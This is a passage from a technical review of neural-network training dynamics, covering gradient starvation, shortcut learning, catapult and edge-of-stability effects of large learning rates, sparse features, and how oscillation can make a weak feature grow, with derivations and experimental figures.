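The linear model used earlier for squared loss, with the strong example $x = y(\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{v})$, is enough to show the effect. Write $a = \langle w, \mathbf{u} \rangle$ and $b = \langle w, \mathbf{v} \rangle$, so that $yf = a + b$. One cross-entropy step changes them by

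$$\Delta a = \frac{\eta\,\|\mathbf{u}\|^2}{1 + e^{a+b}}, \qquad \Delta b = \frac{\eta\,\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}{1 + e^{a+b}}.$$

Both changes shrink by the same factor as the strong feature fits the example. With the lengths from Lu and colleagues' simulation, $b$ is always 1/25 of $a$. Starting from zero and taking small steps, the sum $M = a + b$ satisfies

$$e^M + M - 1 = \eta t\,\big(\|\mathbf{u}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{v}\|^2\big).$$

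For $b$ to reach 1, $M$ has to reach 26, which takes about 47 billion$/\eta$ steps. Without the strong feature, $b$ would reach 1 in $17/\eta$ steps.

Pezeshki and colleagues study a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its weights, and add a penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the total loss. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so, measured from their starting values, the weights satisfy

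$$w^* = \frac{1}{\mu} \sum_i g_i\, y_i\, \phi_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{y_i f_i}},$$

where $\phi_i$ is the gradient of the output on example $i$ with respect to the weights. An example contributes to the final weights in proportion to $g_i$. If the strong feature has already fitted it, $g_i$ is small, and the example adds little of any other feature it contains.

For their formal definition, they take as features the principal directions of the vectors $y_i \phi_i$. Each direction $j$ has a strength $s_j$, its singular value, and the trained network has a response $z_j^*$ to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

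$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if strengthening the first feature weakens the final response to the second. They prove this for two features that overlap slightly in the examples, with $s_1 > s_2$.

The loss in this model has a single minimum, and Pezeshki and colleagues note that the learning rate does not affect the point where their dynamics settle. A large rate could still matter if training stopped early, as in Nakkiran's example, or if the network departed from the linear approximation.

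### A penalty on large outputs

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the outputs, $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\sum_i f_i^2$. With $M = yf$, the factor in each example's gradient changes from $1/(1 + e^M)$ to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^M} - \mu M.$$

This is zero at a finite value of $M$, about 3.4 for $\mu = 0.01$, and negative above it. Cross-entropy now has a target that the output can overshoot, as squared loss does. In the linearised model, every training example settles at the same $M$ however strong its features are.

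Pezeshki and colleagues tested the spectral decoupling penalty on coloured digits. The network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and a quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that recognised every digit would score 75%. The colour agreed with the label on 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in another, but on only 10% of the test images. Ordinary cross-entropy training reached 23.7% test accuracy, and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%.

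With the penalty, the network still learned the colour. On coloured images without a digit, both networks scored 9.4%, so both followed the colour. The network trained with the penalty was less confident about the colour, which allowed the digit's shape to outweigh it when both were present.

These accuracies are weak evidence that starvation was the cause. The researchers tuned the penalty on the test data, as was usual for this benchmark. And colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so even a network that had learned both perfectly would lower its training loss by relying on colour.

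CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, does not have the second problem because hair colour itself determines the label, blond or dark. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training pictures. The penalty raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40.35% to 83.24% but lowered average accuracy from 94.61% to 91.64%. For this result, Pezeshki and colleagues penalised the distance of the network's output from a chosen value instead of from zero, and tuned four settings for the worst group's accuracy. That tuning requires some examples whose groups are known, though the training does not.

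### Learning the signal or memorising the noise

Examples without the strong feature are not affected by gradient starvation, but a network can fit them by memorising their noise, as in Li and colleagues' proof. In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022) work out when this happens in a model with only one feature, where no stronger feature competes with it.

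The inputs are like Lu and colleagues' weak examples, but with two patches instead of three. One holds the signal, $y \cdot \mathbf{v}$, and the other holds Gaussian noise $\xi$ in $d$ dimensions, perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$ and with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each direction. The noise has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mathbf{v}\|}{\sigma\sqrt d}.$$

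The network has $m$ filters for each class. A filter with weights $w$ outputs $h(\langle w, p \rangle)$ on a patch $p$, where $h(s) = \max(0, s)^q$ and $q > 2$. Cao and colleagues train the network on $n$ examples with cross-entropy loss and full-batch gradient descent. They keep the learning rate below the smaller of $1/\|\mathbf{v}\|^2$ and $1/(\sigma^2 d)$, up to logarithmic factors.

Every update is a combination of the signal and the noise vectors in the training set. The weights of a filter for class $+1$ therefore always have the form

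$$w_t = w_0 + \gamma_t \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2} + \sum_{i=1}^n c_{i,t} \frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2}.$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ measures how much of the signal the filter has learned, and $c_i$ how much of example $i$'s noise it has memorised. One step changes them by

$$\Delta\gamma = \frac{\eta}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\, h'(\langle w, y_i\mathbf{v} \rangle)\,\|\mathbf{v}\|^2, \qquad \Delta c_i = \frac{\eta}{nm}\, g_i\, h'(\langle w, \xi_i \rangle)\,\|\xi_i\|^2,$$

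where the second formula is for examples of the filter's own class. The signal collects updates from many examples, while each noise vector collects them from just one. Noise can still win because it may be much longer than the signal.

The outcome depends on which grows large first. Early in training every $g_i$ is about $1/2$. Because $h'(s)$ is proportional to $s^{q-1}$, each inner product grows slowly at first and then takes off. A quantity $s$ that starts at $s_0$ and grows by $C s^{q-1}$ per step takes off after a time proportional to $1/(C s_0^{q-2})$. For the signal, $C$ is proportional to $\eta\|\mathbf{v}\|^2/m$ and $s_0$ to $\|\mathbf{v}\|$. For the noise, $C$ is proportional to $\eta\|\xi\|^2/(nm)$ and $s_0$ to $\|\xi\|$. The ratio of the two times is then

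$$\frac{T_{\text{noise}}}{T_{\text{signal}}} \approx n\left(\frac{\|\mathbf{v}\|}{\|\xi\|}\right)^q = n \cdot \text{SNR}^q.$$

Cao and colleagues prove that this quantity separates two outcomes, up to logarithmic factors. If it is well above 1, the network learns the signal, and both training and test loss become small. If it is well below 1, the network memorises noise, so the training loss becomes small but the test loss stays high. With $q = 3$ and 1,000 examples, the threshold is a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.1. The learning rate cancels out of this quantity, so within the range the theorem allows, changing the rate affects how long training takes but not whether the network learns the signal or memorises noise.

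The same race suggests that a strong feature would make a weak one harder to learn. Once the network has fitted the strong examples, it learns $\mathbf{v}$ mainly from the weak ones. If these are one in eight, as in Lu and colleagues' simulation, the number of useful examples falls from 1,000 to 125, and the weak feature needs a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.2 instead of 0.1. This extrapolates from a theorem about data with only one feature, so it is no more than a rough estimate.

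The theorem applies only in very high dimensions. For $q = 3$, it requires $d$ to be at least of the order of $m^4 n^4$, which is over $10^{12}$ for 1,000 examples. It also excludes the ordinary ReLU function, for which $h'$ is constant and the growth of inner products does not accelerate in this way. *Benign Overfitting for Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) gives separate bounds for ReLU.

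### Does the loss itself favour the shortcut?

On the starvation account, a network misses the weak feature because it learns the strong one first. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead blame the solution that cross-entropy training heads towards, in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They consider tasks in which a stable feature always determines the label, so a network could reach zero loss without any shortcut.

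One example is a linear model with 300 inputs. The first is $10z$, where the shortcut $z = \pm 1$ matches the label in 90% of training examples and 10% of test examples. The second is the label itself, and the other 298 are noise. After 50,000 epochs, the model had fitted all 1,000 training examples with a loss of about $10^{-9}$, but its test accuracy was below 40%. It correctly classified about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of those where the shortcut conflicted with it.

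If a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy gradually turns the model's weights towards the max-margin solution. This is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin $y_i \langle w, x_i \rangle$ of at least 1. With a weight of 1 on the stable feature and 0 elsewhere, every margin is 1 and the squared length is 1.

The shortcut can be cheaper. Let its input be $Bz$, with $B = 10$ as before. A weight of $1/B$ gives a margin of 1 to the examples it matches and $-1$ to the $k$ bias-conflicting examples, which need another 2 from somewhere. The model can get this from their noise $\delta_i$, with noise weights $\tfrac{2}{d}\sum_i y_i \delta_i$ summed over the conflicting examples. The total squared length is about

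$$\frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{d}.$$

For 10 conflicting examples and 1,000 dimensions, this is 0.05. The noise weights also change the margins of the other examples, and correcting for that raises the value to roughly 0.13 in a training set of 2,000. This is still far below 1, so the max-margin solution relies on the shortcut and memorises the exceptions.

Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut contributes more than the stable feature, with high probability, if fewer than a tenth of the examples conflict and $d$ and $B$ are large enough. Their result also covers models with fewer weights than training examples, so an excess of weights can't be the only cause of shortcut learning. They propose losses that fall until an example's margin reaches a target and then rise. If every example has exactly the same margin and there are more examples than weights, the only solution in their linear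 model uses the stable feature alone.

Spectral decoupling also gives each example a finite target, so the success of either remedy would not show which explanation is right. The 50,000 epochs of training don't show this either, because at a loss of $10^{-9}$ the gradients are so small that starvation would also have nearly stopped learning.

For a linear model, one could compute the max-margin solution without gradient descent. If the trained model relied on the shortcut more than this solution does, the difference would have to come from the path of training. Another test is to start from weights that already use the stable feature. Starvation should do little to move the network away from a feature that already fits the data, whereas a max-margin preference should pull it towards the shortcut. Shah and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They started networks from weights that relied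 on the banded numbers, then added a simple feature to the data. The networks began to use the simple feature as well, but they did not always stop using the banded numbers. The starting point therefore mattered, although Shah and colleagues suggest that the networks may have picked up the simple feature because their initial loss was not quite zero.

A further test is to change only the learning rate, as Barsbey and colleagues later did when comparing networks. The max-margin solution depends on the training data and not on $\eta$, so the max-margin explanation would fail for two linear models that converged to different solutions when trained at different rates. The test is less decisive in a deep network, because several solutions can each have the largest margin among their neighbours, and the learning rate might determine which one training reaches. An effect of the learning rate would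 also be a problem for the simple form of gradient starvation, in which steps are small and only the product of $\eta$ and the number of steps matters.

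## Unstable training, loss spikes and sparse features, 2020 to 2024

Li and colleagues attributed the benefit of a large learning rate to the noise it adds. From 2020, researchers studied what large steps do without noise. In *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020), Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues started training at rates above the stability threshold, where a quadratic loss would diverge. They found that the loss of a wide network often rises sharply for a few steps and then falls, leaving the weights in a region of lower curvature. They called this the catapult effect. It also occurs with full-batch gradient descent, so it does not depend on random batches.

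### The catapult

Their simplest model has a single training example, with input 1 and label 0. The network has $n$ hidden neurons and no nonlinearity. Its output is $f = \langle p, q \rangle / \sqrt n$, where the vectors $p$ and $q$ hold the weights of the two layers, and its loss is $f^2/2$. The curvature is

$$\lambda = \frac{\|p\|^2 + \|q\|^2}{n},$$

which equals the sharpness when the output is correct. One step of gradient descent changes the output and the curvature by these exact rules:

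$$f_{t+1} = \Big(1 - \eta\lambda_t + \frac{\eta^2 f_t^2}{n}\Big) f_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \frac{\eta f_t^2}{n}\,(\eta\lambda_t - 4).$$

In a wide network, the terms divided by $n$ are negligible at first. Each step then multiplies $f$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$, as on a quadratic loss, so if $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2, the output flips sign at every step and grows in magnitude. Once $f^2$ is comparable to $n$, the second rule starts to lower the curvature $\lambda$, as long as $\eta\lambda$ is below 4. The oscillations die out after $\lambda$ falls below $2/\eta$.

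For example, take $n = 1{,}000$, a starting curvature of 2, a starting output of 1 and $\eta = 1.5$, so that the threshold $2/\eta$ is 1.33:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output $f$ | 1 | −2.0 | 4.0 | −7.8 | 14.1 | −19.2 | 8.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Loss | 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 30 | 99 | 185 | 37 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Curvature $\lambda$ | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.52 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

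The loss rises 370-fold before it falls, and the curvature drops to less than a tenth of its starting value. At a learning rate below 1, the curvature would have stayed near 2.

With many training examples, the errors grow fastest along the top eigenvector of the neural tangent kernel. Each entry of this matrix is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output on a pair of examples. If most examples share a strong feature, it dominates the top eigenvector, so the swings should mainly affect the network's response to that feature.

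Lewkowycz and colleagues used only squared loss and left open what happens with cross-entropy. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) describes a catapult under logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, in deep networks without nonlinearities. Whether it occurs depends on how well the classes can be separated. At learning rates in the catapult range, these networks also ended in flatter minima and did best on new data, although training used no random batches.

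### How wide the useful range is

In the simple model, catapults occur at learning rates between $2/\lambda_0$ and $4/\lambda_0$, where $\lambda_0$ is the curvature at the start of training. Above $4/\lambda_0$, the curvature rises instead of falling, and training diverges. Lewkowycz and colleagues found in experiments that networks with ReLU neurons tolerate rates up to about $12/\lambda_0$, roughly six times the smallest rate that causes a catapult. For a 28-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10, catapults began at a rate of about 0.14, which implies a maximum near 0.84.

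After a fixed number of steps, learning rates close to the maximum gave the best accuracy, and accuracy dropped sharply beyond it. This comparison puts small rates at a disadvantage because the weights have had less chance to move. So the researchers also trained each network until the product of the learning rate and the number of steps reached a set value. They then trained all the networks further at the same small rate, so that none ended with more noise than the others.

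The best starting rate for the WideResNet was still above the catapult threshold. A smaller convolutional network, however, had about the same accuracy at every rate up to the maximum, so the catapult range offered it no advantage. The researchers also found no correlation between that network's curvature and its accuracy.

### Sharpness that climbs to the threshold

A catapult starts from a sharpness that is already too high for the learning rate. Cohen and colleagues showed that the sharpness can also start below the threshold and reach it later, because it tends to rise during training, which they call progressive sharpening.

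In one experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The learning rate was 0.01, which gives a sharpness threshold of 200. Once the sharpness crossed this threshold, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction. The oscillation was at first too small to affect the loss, but about 215 steps later the loss spiked. Training then recovered and continued at the edge of stability.

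To test whether the learning rate was holding the sharpness down, they cut the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 during another run. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped at the new threshold of 300. Annealing the learning rate can therefore undo some of the flatness that a large rate produces, even if the network keeps what it learned at that rate.

Not every run shows progressive sharpening. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 200,000 steps at very low learning rates ended with lower sharpness than they started with, and their loss had hardly fallen. Sharpness rose above its initial value only at intermediate rates, and it followed the edge-of-stability rule only at high ones.

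### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why the sharpness stops at the threshold. They track $x$, the displacement of the weights along the sharpest direction, and $y$, the amount by which the sharpness $S$ exceeds $2/\eta$. These quantities go through a repeating cycle of four stages.

While $x$ is small, ordinary gradient descent raises the sharpness $S$ by $\eta\alpha$ per step, where $\alpha = -\nabla L \cdot \nabla S$ is positive when the direction that lowers the loss $L$ also raises the sharpness.

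Once $y$ is positive, the weights overshoot along the sharpest direction. Each step multiplies $x$ by about $-(1 + \eta y)$, so the displacement alternates in sign and grows.

The growing oscillation then pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. To see why, average the loss over the two sides of a swing of size $x$ along the sharpest direction $e$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[L(\theta + xe) + L(\theta - xe)\big] \approx L(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 S(\theta).$$

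The slopes on the two sides cancel, but the curvature term remains. Descent on this average therefore also reduces $S$, and the pull is stronger for wider swings. With $\beta = \|\nabla S\|^2$, the two quantities change by

$$x_{t+1} \approx -(1 + \eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} \approx y_t + \eta\Big(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta x_t^2\Big).$$

When the swing exceeds $\delta = \sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$, the sharpness begins to fall. Once the sharpness drops below $2/\eta$, $y$ is negative, the swings shrink, and the cycle starts again. Under these equations, if the swing is a tenth of $\delta$ when the sharpness first crosses $2/\eta$, it grows to about $2.5\,\delta$ before it shrinks.

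Over many cycles, gradient descent roughly follows the path it would take if the sharpness were constrained to stay at or below $2/\eta$. Damian and colleagues prove this assuming that only one direction is unstable at a time and that the sharpness would otherwise keep rising. The mechanism also requires a network that is nonlinear in its weights. In the linear model with squared loss, the sharpness depends only on the data, so $\nabla S$ is zero and nothing stops the swings from growing.

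Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, objects that this explains why the sharpness stays near the threshold but not why training must get there from an arbitrary starting point. His own argument uses an exact identity. If $d_k$ is the step at time $k$ and $r_k$ is a weighted average of the loss's curvature along it, then

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \|d_k\|^2 \Big(\frac{2}{\eta} - r_k\Big) = 2\,\big(L(w_0) - L(w_K)\big).$$

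The loss has a lowest possible value, so the right-hand side can't grow without limit. If the squared step lengths add up to a large enough total, the average curvature along the steps must come close to $2/\eta$. If the network converges quickly, the total stays small and the argument barely constrains the curvature.

### What changes with small batches

With small batches, the full-batch sharpness settles below $2/\eta$, and smaller batches hold it lower. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, identify another quantity that does settle at the threshold. They call it Batch Sharpness:

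$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_B\big[g_B^\top H_B\, g_B\big]}{\mathbb{E}_B\big[\|g_B\|^2\big]}.$$

Here $g_B$ and $H_B$ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on batch $B$ alone. The ratio measures the curvature of a batch's loss in the direction that batch moves the weights. In networks trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, it rose to $2/\eta$ and stayed there for every batch size and learning rate shown.

In the linear model of strong and weak examples, with the feature lengths from Lu and colleagues' simulation, full-batch training is stable at a learning rate of 0.5, where the curvature threshold is 4. Training on single examples at the same rate is unstable. The loss on one strong example has a curvature of 4.16 along its own gradient, so a step on that example multiplies its residual by $-1.08$.

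Noise also makes SGD oscillate, independently of curvature, because different batches pull the weights in different directions. Andreyev and Beneventano distinguish the two causes by raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch during training. An oscillation caused by noise widens and then settles, while one caused by curvature gives way to a catapult. In their networks, noise caused oscillation during most of training, but these changes triggered catapults only after Batch Sharpness had reached $2/\eta$. An oscillating loss alone therefore doesn't show that a network is training at the edge of stability.

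### Loss spikes and the features of the target function

These results don't yet show what the network learns. In *Catapults in SGD*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ask whether the loss spikes in SGD are catapults and whether they improve the network's features.

For each batch, they computed the critical learning rate above which a step on that batch is unstable. They trained a two-layer network on 128 CIFAR-10 images and looked at every step that raised the training loss. In 97% of these cases, the learning rate was above the critical rate of the current batch. The figures were 95% and 96% for two five-layer networks. In a separate test, they made a data set of 100 examples in which one example had a critical rate four times lower than the others, and chose a learning rate in between. The loss spiked only when that example came up. (Later work asks which examples drive the oscillation in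 ordinary data and which benefit from it.)

To measure features, they use the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input, which is large for the inputs that affect the output most. If $s_i$ is this gradient for example $i$, written as a column, the average gradient outer product is the matrix

$$G = \frac{s_1 s_1^\top + \dots + s_n s_n^\top}{n}.$$

The alignment is the cosine similarity between this matrix and the corresponding matrix for the true function. One of the true functions is $x_1 x_2$, where each input has 100 independent Gaussian coordinates. The matrix for $x_1 x_2$ has a 1 in each of the first two diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. A network equally sensitive to all 100 coordinates would have an alignment of only 0.14.

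They trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden neurons on 2,000 examples of this function, at half the critical rate for the full training set:

| Batch size | 5 | 10 | 50 | 2,000 (full batch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Test loss | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Always predicting zero would give a test loss of about 1. Smaller batches caused more catapults, which Zhu and colleagues think explains the improvement. When they lowered the learning rate to one fortieth of the critical rate, the batch size made little difference. But a lower rate also reduces the effect of noise, so this comparison doesn't show whether the catapults or the noise caused the improvement.

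Their full-batch runs are better evidence because they contain no batch noise. While training on $x_1 x_2$, they raised the learning rate six times, ending at 80, to set off repeated catapults. The alignment improved and the test loss fell as the number of catapults grew. Zhu and colleagues also found that after several catapults, a network can train at a rate that would have made it diverge if used from the start. The limit of $12/\lambda_0$ thus applies to the initial rate, and later limits depend on how far the curvature has fallen.

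The benefit of catapults depends on the target function. When the target was the length of the input, which depends on all coordinates equally, repeated catapults improved neither the alignment nor the test loss. Networks can also learn good features without catapults. Those that started from weights ten times smaller reached better alignment and lower test error than networks that had gone through several catapults.

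The true function is unknown for photographs, so the researchers used an accurate network as the reference instead. For pictures of house numbers, they used a WideResNet with 97.2% test accuracy. If the reference network relied on a shortcut, another network could raise its alignment by learning the same shortcut. High alignment on photographs is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a core feature.

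### Sparse features

Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, study the period when the training loss stays high before the learning rate is cut. The longer this plateau lasted, the better their networks did on new data. In a typical comparison, an 18-layer ResNet had a test error on CIFAR-10 of 12% or 35% depending on the learning rate and its schedule. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the plateau to weights that bounce between the two sides of a valley in the loss, whereas in the model of Li and colleagues, the loss levels off because the network can't yet learn some of the examples.

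They prove that this can happen for SGD on a loss with one weight. The update rule is the same as in Hofmann's example, except that each training example has its own effective learning rate. If all these rates lie between 1 and 1.25, the weight eventually alternates between the two sides of the minimum and the loss never settles, whatever order the training examples come in.

A large learning rate keeps the loss on a plateau, so the noise in SGD continues to act on the weights. A step on one random example is the same as a full-batch step with random errors added to the labels, and the variance of these errors is proportional to the training loss. At a small learning rate, the loss soon approaches zero and the noise disappears with it.

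A diagonal linear network illustrates the effect of the noise. Its output is $\sum_i a_i b_i x_i$, where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are trainable weights. The gradient for $a_i$ contains the factor $b_i$, and the gradient for $b_i$ contains $a_i$, so the noise multiplies the weights instead of adding to them. Repeated random multiplication tends to shrink a number. If each step multiplies a number by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, its expected value stays the same, but ten multiplications by each factor leave it at about 6% of its starting value. The gradient keeps restoring the weights needed to fit the data, while the others shrink towards zero.

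Andriushchenko and colleagues trained such a network on 80 examples with 200 inputs each, only 20 of which affected the label. They kept a large learning rate for 10%, 30% or 50% of training. The longer they kept it, the lower the final test loss and the fewer inputs the network used. Full-batch gradient descent with large steps did not generally find the sparsest solution, so in this model the result requires both large steps and random batches.

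In deep networks, they measured the average share of a layer's neurons that are active and distinct, counting neurons whose activations have a correlation of at least 0.95 as one. They trained a 100-layer DenseNet, a convolutional network, on three sets of photographs, using batches of 256 and increasing the learning rate gradually at the start. Near the output, the share was typically 50% to 60% at small learning rates and 10% to 20% at larger ones. On CIFAR-100, without momentum or altered copies of the images, the test error was 60% at a small rate and 35% at a large one.

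A learning rate that is too large can remove features that the network needs. In a small test, a network of 100 neurons trained at very large rates became too simple to fit all 12 training points. In some cases sparsity and accuracy improved together, but Andriushchenko and colleagues say they don't know whether one causes the other on natural images.

Sparsity also does not necessarily help a network learn a weak feature. In the joined images of Shah and colleagues, the digit alone determines every label, so a network that favours few features can fit the labels without using the vehicles. The result should differ when some training examples contradict the strong feature. In the linear example of Puli and colleagues, the shortest weight vector relies on the shortcut and memorises the exceptions, but the sparsest one uses only the stable feature. Barsbey and colleagues later tested whether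 sparsity accounts for robustness in real networks.

### Whether flatness is the cause

Lewkowycz and colleagues expected large learning rates to help because they lead to flatter minima, which earlier studies had linked to better accuracy on new data. Their smaller convolutional network did not fit this pattern. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) argue more generally in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* that low sharpness alone does not improve test accuracy. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite them for the finding that full-batch gradient descent with large steps, unlike SGD, can reach flat solutions that do poorly on new data.

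Sharpness also depends on how the weights represent a function. In the two-layer model used for the catapult, multiplying $p$ by 10 and dividing $q$ by 10 leaves the output the same for every input, so the test accuracy can't change. But if the two vectors began with equal length, the curvature becomes about 50 times as high. Sharpness alone therefore can't determine how well a network does on new data. The two may still be linked in practice, because gradient descent from ordinary starting weights may never reach such lopsided solutions.

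The two measures of features avoid this problem. Alignment depends only on the function the network computes. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's activation by a positive number doesn't change whether the neuron is active or how it correlates with other neurons, so the count of distinct active neurons also stays the same.

Features can also explain why some flat networks do poorly. Andriushchenko and colleagues think full-batch training lacks the noise that removes unnecessary features. Zhu and colleagues found that catapults improved features in full-batch training too, so some kinds of improvement don't require noise. This finding is compatible with the view of Andriushchenko and colleagues, because Zhu and colleagues did not show that full-batch training finds the sparsest solution.

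The clearest evidence that flatness alone is not enough to lower test loss comes from an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues trained networks to predict the length of the input. By their definition, every catapult lowers the norm of the tangent kernel, their measure of curvature. Yet repeated catapults on this task did not reduce the test loss or improve the alignment. This result is expected if catapults help by improving features, but it comes from a single artificial task.

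## How oscillation makes a weak feature grow, 2023

Zhu and colleagues found that catapults can improve a network's features, but their measurements don't explain why a spike in the loss would favour one feature over another. Lu and colleagues propose a mechanism and show it in a very small model, a network trained on a single noiseless example that contains a strong and a weak feature. A large learning rate can make the weak feature grow many times over, while a small rate leaves it close to its starting value.

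The earlier linear model can't show this effect. Each of its steps adds a multiple of the residual to both coefficients, so the change in the weak coefficient is always the same small fraction of the change in the strong one. If the strong coefficient oscillates and returns to its starting value, the weak one does too. In the network of Lu and colleagues, a step multiplies the coefficients instead of adding to them, so one coefficient can return to its starting value while the other does not.

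### One example and two coefficients

The example has two patches, $y\mathbf{u}$ and $y\mathbf{v}$, where the strong feature $\mathbf{u}$ is perpendicular to the weak feature $\mathbf{v}$. The network has $m$ neurons for each class. Each neuron takes the inner product of its weights with each patch and applies the squared ReLU function, which sets negative results to zero and squares positive ones. Neurons for the correct class move the output towards the label, and neurons for the other class move it away.

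Let $F = y f(x)$ be the output multiplied by the label. A perfect fit has $F = 1$, and the residual, also multiplied by the label, is $1 - F$. For neuron $r$ of the correct class, write $a_r = \langle w_r, y\mathbf{u} \rangle$ for its strong coefficient and $b_r = \langle w_r, y\mathbf{v} \rangle$ for its weak one. Then

$$F = A + B, \qquad A = \frac{1}{m}\sum_r a_r^2, \qquad B = \frac{1}{m}\sum_r b_r^2,$$

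where the sums run over the positive coefficients. A negative coefficient produces no output and has no gradient, so it never changes. The formula also leaves out the neurons for the other class. Their output is tiny at the start, and as long as $F$ is below 1, training either shrinks it or switches it off.

The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-F)^2$. The gradient of $F$ with respect to the weights of neuron $r$ is $\tfrac{2}{m}(a_r\, y\mathbf{u} + b_r\, y\mathbf{v})$, so one step changes these weights by

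$$\Delta w_r = \frac{2\eta}{m}(1 - F)\,\big(a_r\, y\mathbf{u} + b_r\, y\mathbf{v}\big).$$

Take the inner product with $y\mathbf{u}$. The second term vanishes because the features are perpendicular, and the first gives a multiple of $a_r$ itself. The same works for $y\mathbf{v}$, so the two update rules are

$$a_r \leftarrow a_r\,\big(1 + k(1-F)\big), \qquad b_r \leftarrow b_r\,\big(1 + k'(1-F)\big),$$

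$$k = \frac{2\eta\|\mathbf{u}\|^2}{m}, \qquad k' = \frac{2\eta\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}{m}.$$

All positive strong coefficients share one growth factor, whichever neuron they belong to, and all positive weak coefficients share another. The model therefore reduces to two numbers, the strong coefficient $a$ and the weak coefficient $b$.

Lu and colleagues derive these update rules. The calculations that follow are the author's own unless a source is named. The weak part of the output, $B$, is assumed to be small until the discussion of what ends the growth.

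### A small learning rate

At a small learning rate, $F$ rises to 1 and stays there. Each factor is close to 1, so the logarithm of the strong coefficient grows by about $k(1-F)$ per step and that of the weak coefficient by about $k'(1-F)$. The ratio of these two rates is always

$$\alpha = \frac{k'}{k} = \frac{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{u}\|^2}.$$

After $T$ steps the coefficients therefore satisfy

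$$\frac{b_T}{b_0} \approx \left(\frac{a_T}{a_0}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

With lengths of 2 and 0.4, $\alpha$ is 0.04. If the strong coefficient has to grow 20-fold to fit the example, the weak one grows by about 13%, a factor of $20^{0.04}$. Even 1,000-fold growth of the strong coefficient would raise the weak one by only 32%. Once $F$ reaches 1, neither coefficient changes again.

This is gradient starvation in a network with multiplicative updates. Lu and colleagues prove a corresponding bound for learning rates they define as small (here, $k \le 1/3$). Under their conditions, the training loss becomes small while the weak coefficients stay on the scale of their random starting values.

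### Why the residuals do not cancel

Now suppose that the learning rate is large enough for $F$ to keep oscillating around 1. The strong coefficient rises whenever $F$ is below 1 and falls whenever $F$ is above it. If it returns to the same value after a cycle, its growth factors over that cycle must multiply to 1, so their logarithms add up to zero:

$$\sum_t \log\big(1 + k(1-F_t)\big) = 0.$$

But $\log(1+x)$ is less than $x$ for every $x$ other than zero. Replacing each logarithm by $k(1-F_t)$ makes the sum larger, which gives

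$$\sum_t (1 - F_t) > 0.$$

Over each cycle, the output's total shortfall from the label is larger than its total overshoot. The factors multiplying the weak coefficient are so close to 1 that its logarithm grows by almost exactly $k'$ times the difference. The coefficient therefore ends each cycle slightly higher than it began.

The weak coefficient grows because of the same effect that shrinks the unneeded weights in the diagonal network of Andriushchenko and colleagues. A quantity that rises and falls by equal percentages ends up smaller. The strong coefficient swings widely, so it would shrink if the residuals averaged zero. It stays level only because they are positive on average. The weak coefficient receives the same residuals scaled down by a factor of 25, so its average upward push is 1/25 of the strong coefficient's. Its shrinkage is only about 1/625 as large, because shrinkage depends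 on the square of the swing. The push and the shrinkage balance for the strong coefficient, but the push is larger for the weak one, so it grows.

This argument doesn't depend on the output repeating a regular cycle. For any $x > -1$ and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, $\log(1+\alpha x)$ is at least $\alpha\log(1+x)$. Setting $x = k(1-F_t)$ and adding over all steps gives

$$\log\frac{b_T}{b_0} = \alpha \log\frac{a_T}{a_0} + \sum_{t} g_t, \qquad g_t \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,k^2 (1-F_t)^2,$$

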